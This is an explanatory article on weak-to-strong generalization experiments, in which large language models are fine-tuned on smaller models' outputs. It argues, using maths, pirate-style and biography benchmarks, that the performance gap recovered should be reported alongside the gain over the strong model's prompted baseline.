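# When Fine-Tuning on a Weaker Model's Outputs Leaves a Strong Model Worse Than Prompting It

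## The experiment and the scores it needs

Weak-to-strong generalization is a research topic in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers train a capable language model on answers from a less capable one, then measure whether the trained model outperforms its teacher. It often does. But a capable model can usually do a good part of the task before this training if it is simply prompted. On tasks where the model writes out text, the training sometimes leaves it worse than it was when only prompted, even if it outperforms its teacher.

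### Why a weak model stands in for a person

Companies steer language models largely by having people rate answers and training the models to favour the kinds of answers rated highly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that models may produce work too complex for people to judge reliably. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, the people checking it cannot reliably tell whether the code follows their instructions or is safe to run. Their ratings will contain mistakes, and it is unclear what a model more capable than its raters will learn from them.

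In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to experiment on, so the team at OpenAI studied an analogous problem with existing models. The company's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), states the analogy as a question: "can small models supervise large models?" The small model stands in for the human, and the large model stands in for a system too capable for humans to check. The experimenters have the correct answers, so they can measure how well the large model performs, which people supervising a superhuman system could not do.

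A strong student might do more than imitate its weak supervisor, because it has already been trained on an enormous amount of text and may have most of the ability the task needs. If so, the supervisor only has to bring out that ability. But the training objective rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's answers, so the student may learn to copy them, errors included.

Researchers still use the design. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) starts its theoretical analysis from it, and in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave it to a team of autonomous AI agents as a research problem.

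### Three training runs

The experiment needs a dataset with known correct answers, a small model, and a large model. Each of its three steps yields a score on the same test questions.

1. **Make the supervisor.** Burns and colleagues mostly took a small pretrained model, meaning one that had only learned to predict text, and fine-tuned it on correct answers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. For the language tasks they used half of the dataset for this. The supervisor then answered the questions in the other half. Its own test score is the *weak floor*.
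2. **Train the student.** They fine-tuned the large model on that second half, with the supervisor's answers in place of the correct ones. In the basic version nobody removes or repairs the wrong answers. This is *plain weak fine-tuning*, and the result is the *strong student*.
3. **Train a ceiling model.** They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the *strong ceiling*, which Burns and colleagues gloss as the strong model applying everything it knows.

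The supervisor gets correct answers in the first step because it has to resemble a person of limited expertise who can still teach something useful. A small model with no skill at the task would produce noise. The "ceiling" is better thought of as a reference point, since the score depends on which correct answers the experimenters had and how they trained on them, and students in later work have exceeded it.

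In the 2023 results, students outperformed their supervisors in virtually every setting. GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between floor and ceiling on language tasks when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, a system four years older. Students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

### When the output is a whole text

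Most of those tasks had fixed labels. Burns and colleagues converted 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions and replaced the model's output layer with one that had two outputs. The supervisor answered each question with a probability, say 0.8 for yes, and the student learned to match it.

Chess puzzles were the exception because the task was generative. The model read the moves of a game as text and wrote the next move, rather than choosing from a short list of options, but one move is a very short text. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) applied the design to full worked solutions of maths problems. The supervisor wrote a chain of reasoning and a final answer for each question, and the student had only the questions and these *weak outputs* to learn from.

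Training on whole texts works token by token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The procedure is called supervised fine-tuning. Take one question x and the supervisor's text y, which consists of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. At each position t, the student receives the question plus the supervisor's text up to that point, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training then adjusts the student's weights so that the token the supervisor actually wrote becomes more probable. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, write out the quantity that the training minimises, which in slightly simplified notation is

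loss = − Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the first sum runs over all question-and-text pairs and the second over all positions in the text.

This expression doesn't include the correct answer, so a fluent solution counts as much with a wrong result as with the right one. It also gives no special weight to the final answer, which may take up only three of two hundred tokens. The other tokens reflect the supervisor's layout, phrasing, level of detail and choice of method, and the student learns those too. The student also misses some information that a fixed-label student would get. A label of 0.55 shows that the supervisor was close to guessing, but a written solution usually doesn't show this, because the supervisor had to choose one token after another.

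One of the better remedies from 2023 is a loss term from Burns and colleagues that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even against the weak label. For the largest gap between supervisor and student, it raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term is simple to write down when the student chooses between yes and no, but Yang and colleagues point out that it does not extend naturally to open-ended text.

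### What the student could do before

A pretrained or chat model already generates text, so one can often get it to attempt a generative task without further training. *Zero-shot prompting* means giving the model only instructions and the question. For a science dataset, Burns and colleagues told the model that it would see a question followed by an answer, and that it should respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. *Few-shot prompting* adds a handful of solved examples to the prompt. Neither method changes the model's weights. *Weak few-shot prompting* uses examples from the weak supervisor, including any mistakes they contain.

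The *prompted baseline* is the strong model's score with such a prompt before any training on the weak model's outputs. This score depends on the prompt, so choosing a fair prompt takes care. In the early experiments, the baseline was often low enough to ignore. Burns and colleagues tried prompting on seven of their language tasks and found poor accuracy at most model sizes. But for the largest models, prompting with five correctly solved examples came close to fine-tuning on correct answers for many tasks, and prompting with five weakly labeled examples matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels.

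The models in the chess experiments had seen many games during pretraining, all by fairly strong players, so they could propose sensible moves without fine-tuning. When Burns and colleagues added the models' zero-shot scores to their chess results in an appendix, some students of much weaker supervisors scored below the same-sized model without fine-tuning. Comparing against prompting matters more with recent models. In preliminary tests, Yang and colleagues found that examples in the prompt already brought out most of what Llama 3 70B could do on two standard maths benchmarks, and that further training added little or did harm.

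Burns and colleagues think fine-tuning is more likely to scale than prompting. A prompt works by getting the model to continue text in a way that resembles what it has read. People have written plenty about school science and chess, but nobody has written the text that a superhuman system would need to continue. Burns and colleagues therefore expect prompting to look better in today's experiments than it will later. They call part of this argument a conjecture and leave it untested. The argument is a reasonable ground for studying weak training even where a prompt does better, but the prompted score is still needed to tell whether the training improved the model or damaged it.

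### Two zero points

The usual summary of a weak-to-strong experiment is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak floor) / (strong ceiling − weak floor)

It is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it matches the model trained on correct answers. The other quantity needed here is a plain difference in points:

gain over prompting = student − prompted baseline

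In an invented example, the weak supervisor scores 30 out of 100, the strong model scores 60 when prompted, and the ceiling is 70. After plain weak fine-tuning, the student scores 45. It beats its teacher by 15 points, so its PGR is (45 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 15/40, or +0.375. Its gain over prompting is 45 − 60 = −15, so fine-tuning left the strong model worse than prompting did, even though the PGR alone looks like a moderate success.

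If the student had scored 25, PGR would be (25 − 30) / 40 = −0.125. The sign of PGR shows that something went wrong only when the student scores below the floor, as in this case. The table gives the two measures for a range of student scores, with floor, baseline and ceiling unchanged.

| Student's score | PGR | Gain over prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | +0.875 | +5 |
| 60 (same as with no training) | +0.75 | 0 |
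| 45 | +0.375 | −15 |
| 30 (same as the supervisor) | 0 | −30 |
| 25 | −0.125 | −35 |

In the second row, prompting the strong model without the weak training would give a PGR of 0.75. In general, the training has helped only if PGR exceeds (baseline − floor) / (ceiling − floor). The formula for PGR doesn't include the prompted baseline, so a reader who sees only the PGR cannot work out this threshold.

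Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on solutions written by a supervisor with half a billion parameters. On a benchmark of competition problems, the supervisor scored 32.2%, while the student scored 60.2% before training on these solutions and 52.0% after. The ceiling was 80.2%, reached through reinforcement learning (training on rewards for correct answers). The student therefore recovered 41% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, even though its own score fell by 8.2 points. The same student improved on its original score when trained with a better supervisor, so the loss applies to this pairing rather than to the method in general.

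In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied a neighbouring problem, in which a model learns from correctly labelled easy questions and is then tested on hard ones. Their measure, the *supervision gap recovered*, has the same form as PGR but sets zero at the strong model's zero-shot score. They chose it because an untrained strong model could greatly outperform a trained weak one in their experiments, and a comparison with the weak model would then make the student look too good. In the invented case, their formula gives (45 − 60) / (70 − 60) = −1.5, which is correctly negative. The size is less informative because it also depends on the ceiling: with a ceiling of 61, the same 15-point loss would give −15. A difference in points avoids that problem, so it is safer to report next to PGR.

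PGR has a milder version of the same weakness when the floor and ceiling are close. Yang and colleagues report a PGR of about −26% for one pair of models on hard maths problems, which amounts to only eight questions on a test of 500.

A student can fall below its weak teacher, and not only on generative tasks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) finds that plain weak fine-tuning often leaves the strong model worse than its weak supervisors under distribution shift, where the test data differ in kind from the training data. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports a PGR of −10.76% on a yes-or-no reading task for a student trained with the confidence term described above, although plain weak fine-tuning had a positive PGR on the same task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account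 of the work by Wen and colleagues, therefore understates the worst case, which it describes as a student only as good as its weak teacher.

A student can score below its teacher without scoring below its own prompted baseline, so the two failures are not degrees of one thing. A student that gets steadily worse drops below its baseline first only when that baseline is above the weak floor. The baseline can be below the floor because the supervisor has been trained on the task and the strong model has not. A large pretrained model given a bare prompt may ramble, or answer in a form that the scoring program cannot read. If the invented baseline were 20 instead of 60, with the floor still at 30, a student that scored 25 would be worse than its teacher, with a PGR of −0.125, even though training had improved it by 5 points.

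## Maths problems: Llama 2 70B trained on solutions by smaller models

The clearest early measurements come from maths experiments that Yang and colleagues published in 2024. They trained Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, on solutions by the weakest of three smaller supervisor models. On school-level problems, it then scored slightly above that supervisor but 27 points below its own score when prompted with four examples. That loss is far too large to be chance. On competition problems, the trained model got eight fewer test questions right than the supervisor, a gap that chance could easily explain.

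### Data, models and training

The problems came from two standard datasets. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, such as how many hours someone needs to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. MATH consists of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Yang and colleagues split each dataset's training problems into two halves. GSM8K has only 7,473 training problems, so they added similar ones from another project until each half had 7,000. Each half of MATH had 6,000. The GSM8K test has 1,319 questions and the MATH test has 500, of which 262 are from the two hardest levels.

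The three weak supervisors were Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, where "B" stands for billions of parameters. Each trained on correct worked solutions to the first half of the problems, then wrote solutions to the second half for Llama 2 70B to train on. On MATH, most of these solutions were wrong. Only 644 of Gemma's 6,000 solutions and 861 of Mistral's reached the correct answer.

The 70B model was trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices learned in training. If W had 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, and B had 8 columns, training would adjust 128,000 numbers instead of 64 million. The student went through the GSM8K solutions twice and the MATH solutions three times, with eight solutions per update, for roughly 1,750 updates on GSM8K and 2,250 on MATH.

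The ceiling model was also trained with LoRA on the same half of the problems, but with correct solutions. Because the student and the ceiling share the same starting model, questions and training method, a large difference between their scores has to come from the text of the solutions.

For weak few-shot prompting, Yang and colleagues chose four of the supervisor's solutions at random and put them in the prompt without checking them. They also tested Llama 2 70B zero-shot, with and without the instruction to think step by step. In the zero-shot tests, the model first wrote a solution and then continued from the words "The answer is", so that a program could read off the result. This makes it less likely that the zero-shot scores are low only because the program missed correct answers.

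### Gemma 2B as the supervisor on GSM8K

Gemma 2B was the weakest supervisor on GSM8K, and the results with it show the problem most plainly.

| Model and method | Score (%) | Correct out of 1,319 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, zero-shot | 12.36 | 163 |
| Llama 2 70B, zero-shot, step by step | 18.35 | 242 |
| Gemma 2B (weak floor) | 25.17 | 332 |
| Llama 2 70B, plain weak fine-tuning | 29.04 | 383 |
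| Llama 2 70B, weak few-shot prompting | 56.48 | 745 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained on correct solutions (strong ceiling) | 71.95 | 949 |

The student beat its teacher by 3.87 points. The gap between floor and ceiling is 46.78 points, so PGR is 3.87 / 46.78, or about +8%. Judged by PGR alone, the training had a small positive effect.

Whether fine-tuning beat prompting depends on the prompt. The fine-tuned model scored 29.04, which is 10.7 points above the better zero-shot score of 18.35. With weak few-shot prompting, which put four examples in the prompt, the same model scored 56.48 without fine-tuning. That is 27.4 points higher than the fine-tuned model, or 362 more questions answered correctly.

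The few-shot comparison is the more useful one for anyone deciding what to do with a weak supervisor. Weak few-shot prompting needs no correct answers or better teacher, and it uses only four of the same supervisor's solutions, while fine-tuning uses 7,000. Someone with Gemma 2B, Llama 2 70B and a set of unsolved problems could have used either method, and few-shot prompting did almost twice as well.

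The four examples probably helped by showing Llama 2 70B what sort of text to write, a few lines of working followed by a result, and the model could probably already do much of the maths. The examples can hardly have taught it much arithmetic. If Gemma was about as accurate on the training problems as on the test, on average only one of four randomly drawn solutions was right. Yang and colleagues similarly took the low zero-shot scores as a sign that the model's abilities had not yet been brought out. They left those scores out of their main results because weak few-shot prompting did so much better.

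The choice of comparison also changes how effective their own remedy looks. They trained the student only on solutions where the supervisor and the prompted strong model agreed on the answer, and they report a 26.99-point improvement over plain weak fine-tuning. That improvement took the score from 29.04% to 56.03%, which is about what the strong model had already scored with four examples in its prompt. Another version of the same method reached 60.12%, so filtering did improve on prompting, but by roughly 4 points rather than 27.

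### Results for all three supervisors

The table gives the results, in percent, for every supervisor on both datasets. The last column is the gain over weak few-shot prompting, in percentage points.

| Dataset and supervisor | Weak floor | Plain weak fine-tuning | Weak few-shot prompting | Strong ceiling | PGR | Gain over prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 2B | 25.17 | 29.04 | 56.48 | 71.95 | +8.3% | −27.4 |
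| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 33.81 | 42.38 | 59.06 | 71.95 | +22.5% | −16.7 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 59.51 | 61.33 | 61.56 | 71.95 | +14.6% | −0.2 |
| MATH, Llama 2 7B | 4.40 | 5.80 | 11.40 | 17.80 | +10.4% | −5.6 |
| MATH, Gemma 2B | 11.60 | 10.00 | 12.60 | 17.80 | −25.8% | −2.6 |
| MATH, Mistral 7B | 13.60 | 14.40 | 11.80 | 17.80 | +19.0% | +2.6 |

PGR is positive in five of the six rows, but the gain over prompting is negative in five of the six. The two measures also rank the supervisors differently. On GSM8K, PGR is highest for Llama 2 7B, yet training on its solutions left the strong model almost 17 points below the prompted score. With Mistral 7B, PGR is lower, but the strong model fell only 0.2 points, or three questions, below the prompted score. Yang and colleagues note that the differences in PGR between supervisors are not informative, and they use plain accuracy in most of their analysis.

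On GSM8K, the fine-tuned student's score stays within 9 points of its supervisor's, rising from 29% to 42% to 61% as the supervisor's rises from 25% to 34% to 60%. The prompted model's score barely changes, from 56% to 59% to 62%. Few-shot prompting seems to draw mainly on what Llama 2 70B could already do, regardless of which model wrote the examples, whereas fine-tuning on 7,000 solutions moves it towards the level of the model that wrote them. The loss from fine-tuning rather than prompting therefore shrinks as the supervisor improves, and it almost vanishes once the supervisor is about as good as the prompted strong model.

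The same pattern shows up on MATH, with much lower scores. Llama 2 7B, the supervisor, solved only 3 of the 43 easiest test problems. The student trained on its solutions scored 5.80%, higher than the supervisor but lower than even the zero-shot scores of the model without fine-tuning, 6.40% and 7.20%. With Mistral 7B as the supervisor, plain weak fine-tuning did better than weak few-shot prompting, which scored below the supervisor.

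Fine-tuning itself did not damage the model. When Llama 2 70B trained on correct solutions to the same GSM8K problems, it reached 71.95%, at least 10 points above any of the three prompted scores. The MATH ceiling, 17.8% with a single answer, is low but also above all the prompted scores. Even a ceiling like this doesn't capture everything a model can do. With ten sampled attempts at each MATH problem, the ceiling model got at least one right on 43.4% of them.

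### How much could be chance

On the 500-problem MATH test, Llama 2 70B trained on Gemma's solutions scored 10.0% (50 correct answers), while Gemma itself scored 11.6% (58). This was the only one of the six cases in which the student scored below its teacher. Yang and colleagues single it out as evidence that plain fine-tuning on a weaker model's solutions is inadequate for difficult reasoning.

A test is a sample of the problems that one could have asked. If a model would solve a share p of all such problems, its score on n of them varies from sample to sample with a standard error of

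√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500), or 1.3 points, for the student and 1.4 points for the supervisor. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.3² + 1.4²), about 2.0 points. The observed difference of −1.6 points is smaller than one standard error. A 95% interval runs from roughly −5.4 to +2.2 points, so the student could be clearly worse than its supervisor or a little better.

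Both models answered the same 500 problems, which can make the comparison more precise than this. The result then depends on how often one model succeeded where the other failed. A net difference of eight questions would pass the usual 5% significance test only if there were at most twelve such questions, ten that only the supervisor solved and two that only the student solved. The supervisor would therefore have to have solved 48 of the 50 problems the student solved, which would be surprising for two models that each fail about nine times out of ten.

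The PGR of −25.8% looks more dramatic because the floor and ceiling are only 31 questions apart. PGR is −8/31, so each additional correct answer from the student would raise it by about 3 percentage points, and nine more would have made it positive. On GSM8K with the same supervisor, the gap is 617 questions, so one answer moves PGR by less than 0.2 percentage points.

PGR on these 500 problems can differ considerably from PGR on a larger test. In a later study, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek 67B on filtered solutions from a 7B model of the same family and scored the students on both the 500 problems and the full test set of 5,000. One student had a PGR of 100% on the small test and 76% on the large one. Shi, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the small set is representative, and the results are broadly similar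 on the two tests, but this difference of 24 percentage points is almost equal in size to the negative PGR in the Gemma case.

Shi and colleagues also report a GSM8K variant in which the teacher gave only final answers, without working, and the student scored 13.64% to the teacher's 14.6%. The gap is about 13 questions out of 1,319, again less than one standard error. These experiments give little reason to think that training on weak maths solutions makes a student worse than its teacher, but they do not rule it out.

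On GSM8K, Llama 2 70B trained on Gemma 2B's solutions scored 27.4 points lower than it did with few-shot prompting, a loss nearly fifteen times the standard error of the difference (1.9 points). With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, the loss was almost nine standard errors. On MATH, the 5.6-point loss with Llama 2 7B is about three standard errors, so it is probably real too. The other three differences (Mistral 7B on both datasets and Gemma 2B on MATH) are small enough to be chance, including the one case where training beat prompting.

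These calculations account only for chance in the selection of test questions. A second training run or another random draw of four examples would also change the scores, and Yang and colleagues give only one score per setting in their main results. A better-chosen set of examples raised the prompted score with Gemma's solutions from 56.48% to 64.06%, which widens the loss from fine-tuning to 35 points. A different draw would have to cut the prompted score roughly in half to remove the loss.

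### Llama 3 and later maths models

In preliminary tests on GSM8K and MATH, Yang and colleagues found that training Llama 3 70B, the 2024 successor to their main model, gave little or no improvement over few-shot prompting. They attribute this to unstable training and moved to a harder dataset, OlympicArena.

They give no scores for these tests and do not separate training on weak solutions from training on correct ones. If training on correct solutions also failed to improve on prompting, then the strong ceiling was no higher than the prompted baseline, and even a student with a PGR of 100% would have gained nothing from its training. For Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, the ceiling was at least 10 points above the baseline.

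Shi and colleagues later trained Llama 3 70B on solutions by Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the same training questions as Yang and colleagues. Here they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. On GSM8K the supervisor scored 74.8%, the student 75.2% and the ceiling model 80.36%, for a PGR of 7%. On MATH the scores were 23.8%, 27.2% and 33.2%, for a PGR of 36%. Shi and colleagues do not report what Llama 3 70B scored from a prompt before this training, so the published results don't show whether the training helped or did harm. They note that a small chat model can outperform a larger pretrained one whose abilities have not been brought out. If that was so here, the prompted 70B model scored below the supervisor and the training helped. If the earlier remark about few-shot prompting applies instead, the prompted model scored close to the ceiling or above it, and the training did harm.

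*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that Llama 3 70B needed little fine-tuning to show its maths ability. The paper compared pretrained models with the versions their developers had further trained to follow instructions. On GSM8K, with a zero-shot prompt for step-by-step working, the pretrained models did better, and the difference was largest for Llama 3 70B, at 32.67%. The instruction-trained versions caught up only when the prompt included solved examples. So even a developer's own fine-tuning, with no weak supervisor involved, can lower a zero-shot maths score.

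By 2025 the models in these experiments were far better at maths. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the student that Yuan and colleagues used, scored 60.2% on the same 500 MATH problems before any training on weak outputs, compared with 7.2% zero-shot for Llama 2 70B. Even their smallest supervisor scored 32.2%, well above the 17.8% that Llama 2 70B reached after training on correct solutions. When the prompted baseline is this high, training on weak outputs can lower the student's score much further.

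MATH was not the only benchmark on which the student's score fell after training on that supervisor's solutions. The table shows results for the same student and supervisor on four maths benchmarks, with scores in percent and gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Weak floor | Prompted baseline | Plain weak fine-tuning | Strong ceiling | PGR | Gain over prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
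| MATH | 32.20 | 60.20 | 52.00 | 80.20 | +41% | −8.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 9.78 | 25.63 | 16.30 | 42.37 | +20% | −9.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 22.50 | 40.00 | 35.00 | 57.50 | +36% | −5.0 |
| Minerva | 9.93 | 13.60 | 26.84 | 38.24 | +60% | +13.2 |

The student scored higher than its teacher on all four benchmarks but below its own prompted score on three. The loss is about four standard errors on OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad-level problems, and between two and three on MATH. The AMC test has only 40 questions, so the 5-point loss there is a difference of two questions, which by itself isn't evidence of a real decline. Yang and colleagues took the most probable token at each step, but Yuan and colleagues sampled one answer per question with some randomness, so rerunning their evaluation on the same questions would give slightly different scores.

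The student did improve on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and maths questions. Its score nearly doubled after training on solutions by a model that itself scored under 10% there, so it cannot have got that accuracy by copying. More likely, the bare prompt had left much of the student's ability on these questions unused, and even poor solutions helped to bring it out, much as four unchecked examples had done for Llama 2 70B on GSM8K. The prompt already worked better on MATH and OlympiadBench, where the same training run made the model worse.

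## Style learned, accuracy lost: persona, explanation and biography tasks

A maths benchmark gives each student model a single score, so a drop can hide something useful that the student learned from its supervisor. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks with separate scores for the style that the weak supervisor teaches and the quality of the answer. The students were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, chat models from OpenAI. Plain fine-tuning on the weak supervisor's outputs taught them the style but made their answers clearly worse than before.

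Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student outperforms the same model without weak supervision. They therefore require a positive gain over prompting, not just a positive PGR. They fault Burns and colleagues for comparing students with supervisors but not with untrained strong models. This criticism is slightly unfair because the 2023 paper included some prompted scores, though its main results rest on PGR.

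### Talking like a pirate

In the main task, the student had to learn to talk like a pirate. An answer in a pirate's voice can be right or wrong, so voice and accuracy can vary independently. GPT-3.5-Turbo can answer many factual questions but doesn't talk like a pirate unless asked. Small models can produce the voice but get more facts wrong. If the student talks like a pirate after training, it learned that from its supervisor, and if it still answers correctly, it is using knowledge it already had. An ideal student would learn the voice without the mistakes. People supervising a more capable system would likewise want to teach it how to behave while it relies on its own knowledge.

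Four small models wrote the weak outputs: Falcon 7B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. They were instructed to answer only as a pirate would and to stay in character even when they did not know the answer, which encourages confident mistakes. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon opened with "Ahoy, me hearties!" and named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

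The students trained on answers to only the first 100 questions in Dolly, an open dataset from Databricks. In both training and testing, they received a generic instruction to act as an AI assistant, with no mention of pirates. Any pirate talk in the test therefore came from the weak model's outputs.

The test questions came from shortened versions of two public benchmarks, with 100 questions each. AlpacaEval consists of everyday requests to a chatbot, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, rated each answer from 1 to 10 for content and for style. Somerstep and colleagues averaged ten ratings per answer because the ratings vary between attempts. They also ran the same test on the models without fine-tuning, as a zero-shot prompted baseline.

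The trained models scored substantially lower on content than the untrained models, and the loss grew as the quality of the weak outputs fell. One test task was to list words that rhyme with "instruct". Untrained GPT-3.5-Turbo listed "conduct", "construct" and "destruct". After training on Falcon's answers, its response included "I'll be instructin' ye to come up with words that rhyme" but no rhymes.

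This reply has the same greeting and wink as Falcon's answer about Billy the Kid. The student seems to have learned a template (a greeting, one sentence and a wink) and applied it to a question that needed a list. The test questions were new, so it cannot have copied this failure from a weak answer to the same question.

Other failures were factual. Asked how porcupines attack, a student model fine-tuned on Falcon's outputs repeated the popular myth that they shoot their quills at their enemies. GPT-4o scored this answer 8.25 for style and 3.15 for content.

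### What lowered the content score

The grading instructions for the content score list helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy, so a short answer can lose points even if everything in it is true. Falcon's sample answers are one or two sentences long. A student model that learned to be equally brief would score lower for content without becoming less accurate. Users would still get worse answers, but part of the loss may come from shorter answers, which a request for more detail could reverse.

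GPT-4o also had no reference answers for these questions, so it judged the facts from its own knowledge. It gave both ratings in one reply, after being told that the writer should sound like a pirate, so an answer's style could have influenced its content rating. The true loss is larger than measured if GPT-4o rated ordinary answers lower for not sounding like a pirate, and smaller if it rated pirate talk as less helpful.

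Averaging ten ratings of each answer reduces random variation in the grading, but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Suppose content scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The standard error of a mean over 100 questions is then 2.5/√100 = 0.25, and the standard error of the difference between two independent means is about 0.35. By that estimate, chance could easily account for a gap of half a point but not two points.

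The pirate voice probably explains little of the loss. All four supervisors wrote as pirates, yet the loss depended on the quality of their answers. Somerstep and colleagues also trained students on refined text, meaning pirate answers that the strong model wrote after seeing a few of the weak model's. In its refined answer about Billy the Kid, GPT-3.5-Turbo kept the greeting and the wink but named Paul Newman. Students trained on refined text scored close to or above the untrained models on content.

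These students varied in how strongly they talked like pirates, so the comparison is imperfect. Style scores for GPT-4o-mini after training on refined text ranged from 4.10 to 7.99, depending on the supervisor and the benchmark. On one benchmark, three of these students scored 7.7 to 8.0 for style and averaged 7.16 for content. A fourth scored 5.70 for style and 7.58 for content. If the voice accounts for that difference, a strong pirate voice lowers the content score by about 0.4 points, but chance could explain a gap of that size.

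Refined answers are more often correct than weak ones, but they are also on-policy data, meaning text sampled from the model being trained, so their wording and level of detail are already typical of its output. The pirate experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. That would require correct pirate answers from another writer. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) also includes a case where refinement improved on plain weak training but did not match a stand-in for ideal labels.

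### Explaining with analogies

The pirate task is artificial, but people might well need a more capable system to explain difficult subjects. So in another task, the supervisors taught the students to explain science with analogies. GPT-4 wrote the science questions, and Somerstep and colleagues checked that the training and test questions did not overlap. The supervisors had instructions to use analogies and to stay under five sentences. GPT-4o rated each student's answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for use of analogies.

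Somerstep and colleagues present the results as another demonstration that plain weak fine-tuning has the limits seen in the pirate task. The grading is better suited to the question here, because it covers accuracy without adding depth or level of detail. But style and accuracy are harder to separate in this task, because an analogy makes claims about the subject. To explain the principle of least action in physics, Llama 2 7B described a river flowing down a mountain and concluded that a physical system evolves so as to minimise its total energy. The principle is actually about the action, a different quantity that is added up along a system's whole path. A student model that learns to answer like this picks up a habit of loose physics along with the way of explaining.

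Refined text is also a weaker control in this task. In the first version of the paper, GPT-3.5-Turbo did not start using analogies after training on refined answers of the kind used in the pirate task. Any accuracy it kept therefore does not show that a student can learn to use analogies without losing accuracy.

### Biographies with deliberate errors

The clearest numbers come from a task about famous women in 52 male-dominated jobs. A capable model wrote a short, mostly accurate biography of a woman in each job, then rewrote it to include false facts while keeping her name. In one corrupted biography, the astronomer Vera Rubin became a French botanist with a Nobel Prize in Literature. The corrupted biographies stand in for the work of a supervisor who has the right goal, representing women well, but is unreliable on facts.

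Somerstep and colleagues trained one copy of each student on the corrupted biographies and another on improved ones, which the strong model had tried to correct. They then asked the models for biographies of the same 52 women, and GPT-4 rated the biographies' accuracy from 0 to 10. The table gives the average ratings, including those from the first version of the paper, which covered only GPT-3.5-Turbo. The last column is the student's score after training on corrupted biographies minus its score before training.

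| Student | Untrained | Trained on corrupted biographies | Trained on improved biographies | Gain over prompting (corrupted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.97 | 7.80 | 9.03 | −1.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.76 | 6.81 | 8.77 | −1.95 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, first version | 9.47 | 8.73 | 9.48 | −0.74 |

Accuracy fell in all three cases after training on corrupted biographies but not after training on improved ones. The corrupted text therefore caused the drop, rather than further training on biographies of these women in itself.

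The goal carried over to short stories. In the first version, Somerstep and colleagues also asked for a story about a person in each of the 52 jobs, without asking for a woman. GPT-3.5-Turbo made the main character a woman in 60% of the stories before fine-tuning, 98% after fine-tuning on corrupted biographies, and 96% after fine-tuning on improved ones. The students learned the goal about equally well from either set, so the errors in the corrupted biographies had reduced accuracy without making the goal easier to learn.

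The 0.74-point accuracy loss in the first version could be due to chance. The paper gives margins of ±0.26 for the untrained model's accuracy and ±0.36 for the student trained on corrupted biographies. These look like single standard errors, because the margins for the share of women match one standard error for 52 stories. If the two scores are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 0.44, so the loss is only 1.7 standard errors. If the margins in the revised version are similar, the losses there are about 2.6 standard errors for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 4.4 for GPT-4o-mini, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

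This experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the pirate task. The accuracy test covered the same women as the training data, so a student could lose points by repeating false facts from that data. The scores do not show whether it would also make more mistakes about other people. The pirate task used new test questions, so the drop in accuracy there shows that the damage spread beyond the training examples.

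A real weak model's mistakes would also be different. Few small models would generate the claim that Vera Rubin won a Nobel Prize in Literature, and such extreme errors may reduce accuracy more than ordinary ones would. But a strong model could have recognised many of these claims as false, and training on them still lowered its accuracy.

The ratings are limited by GPT-4's knowledge of the women, some of whom are fairly obscure. One corrupted biography described the aerospace engineer Judith Love Cohen as a marine biologist whose emergency system saved the crew of a stranded ship, Arctic Explorer 13. The improved version corrected her profession but kept the invented rescue. Student models trained on improved biographies still scored as well as the untrained models, so either they did not learn such errors or GPT-4 did not detect them.

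### Maths problems with chat models as students

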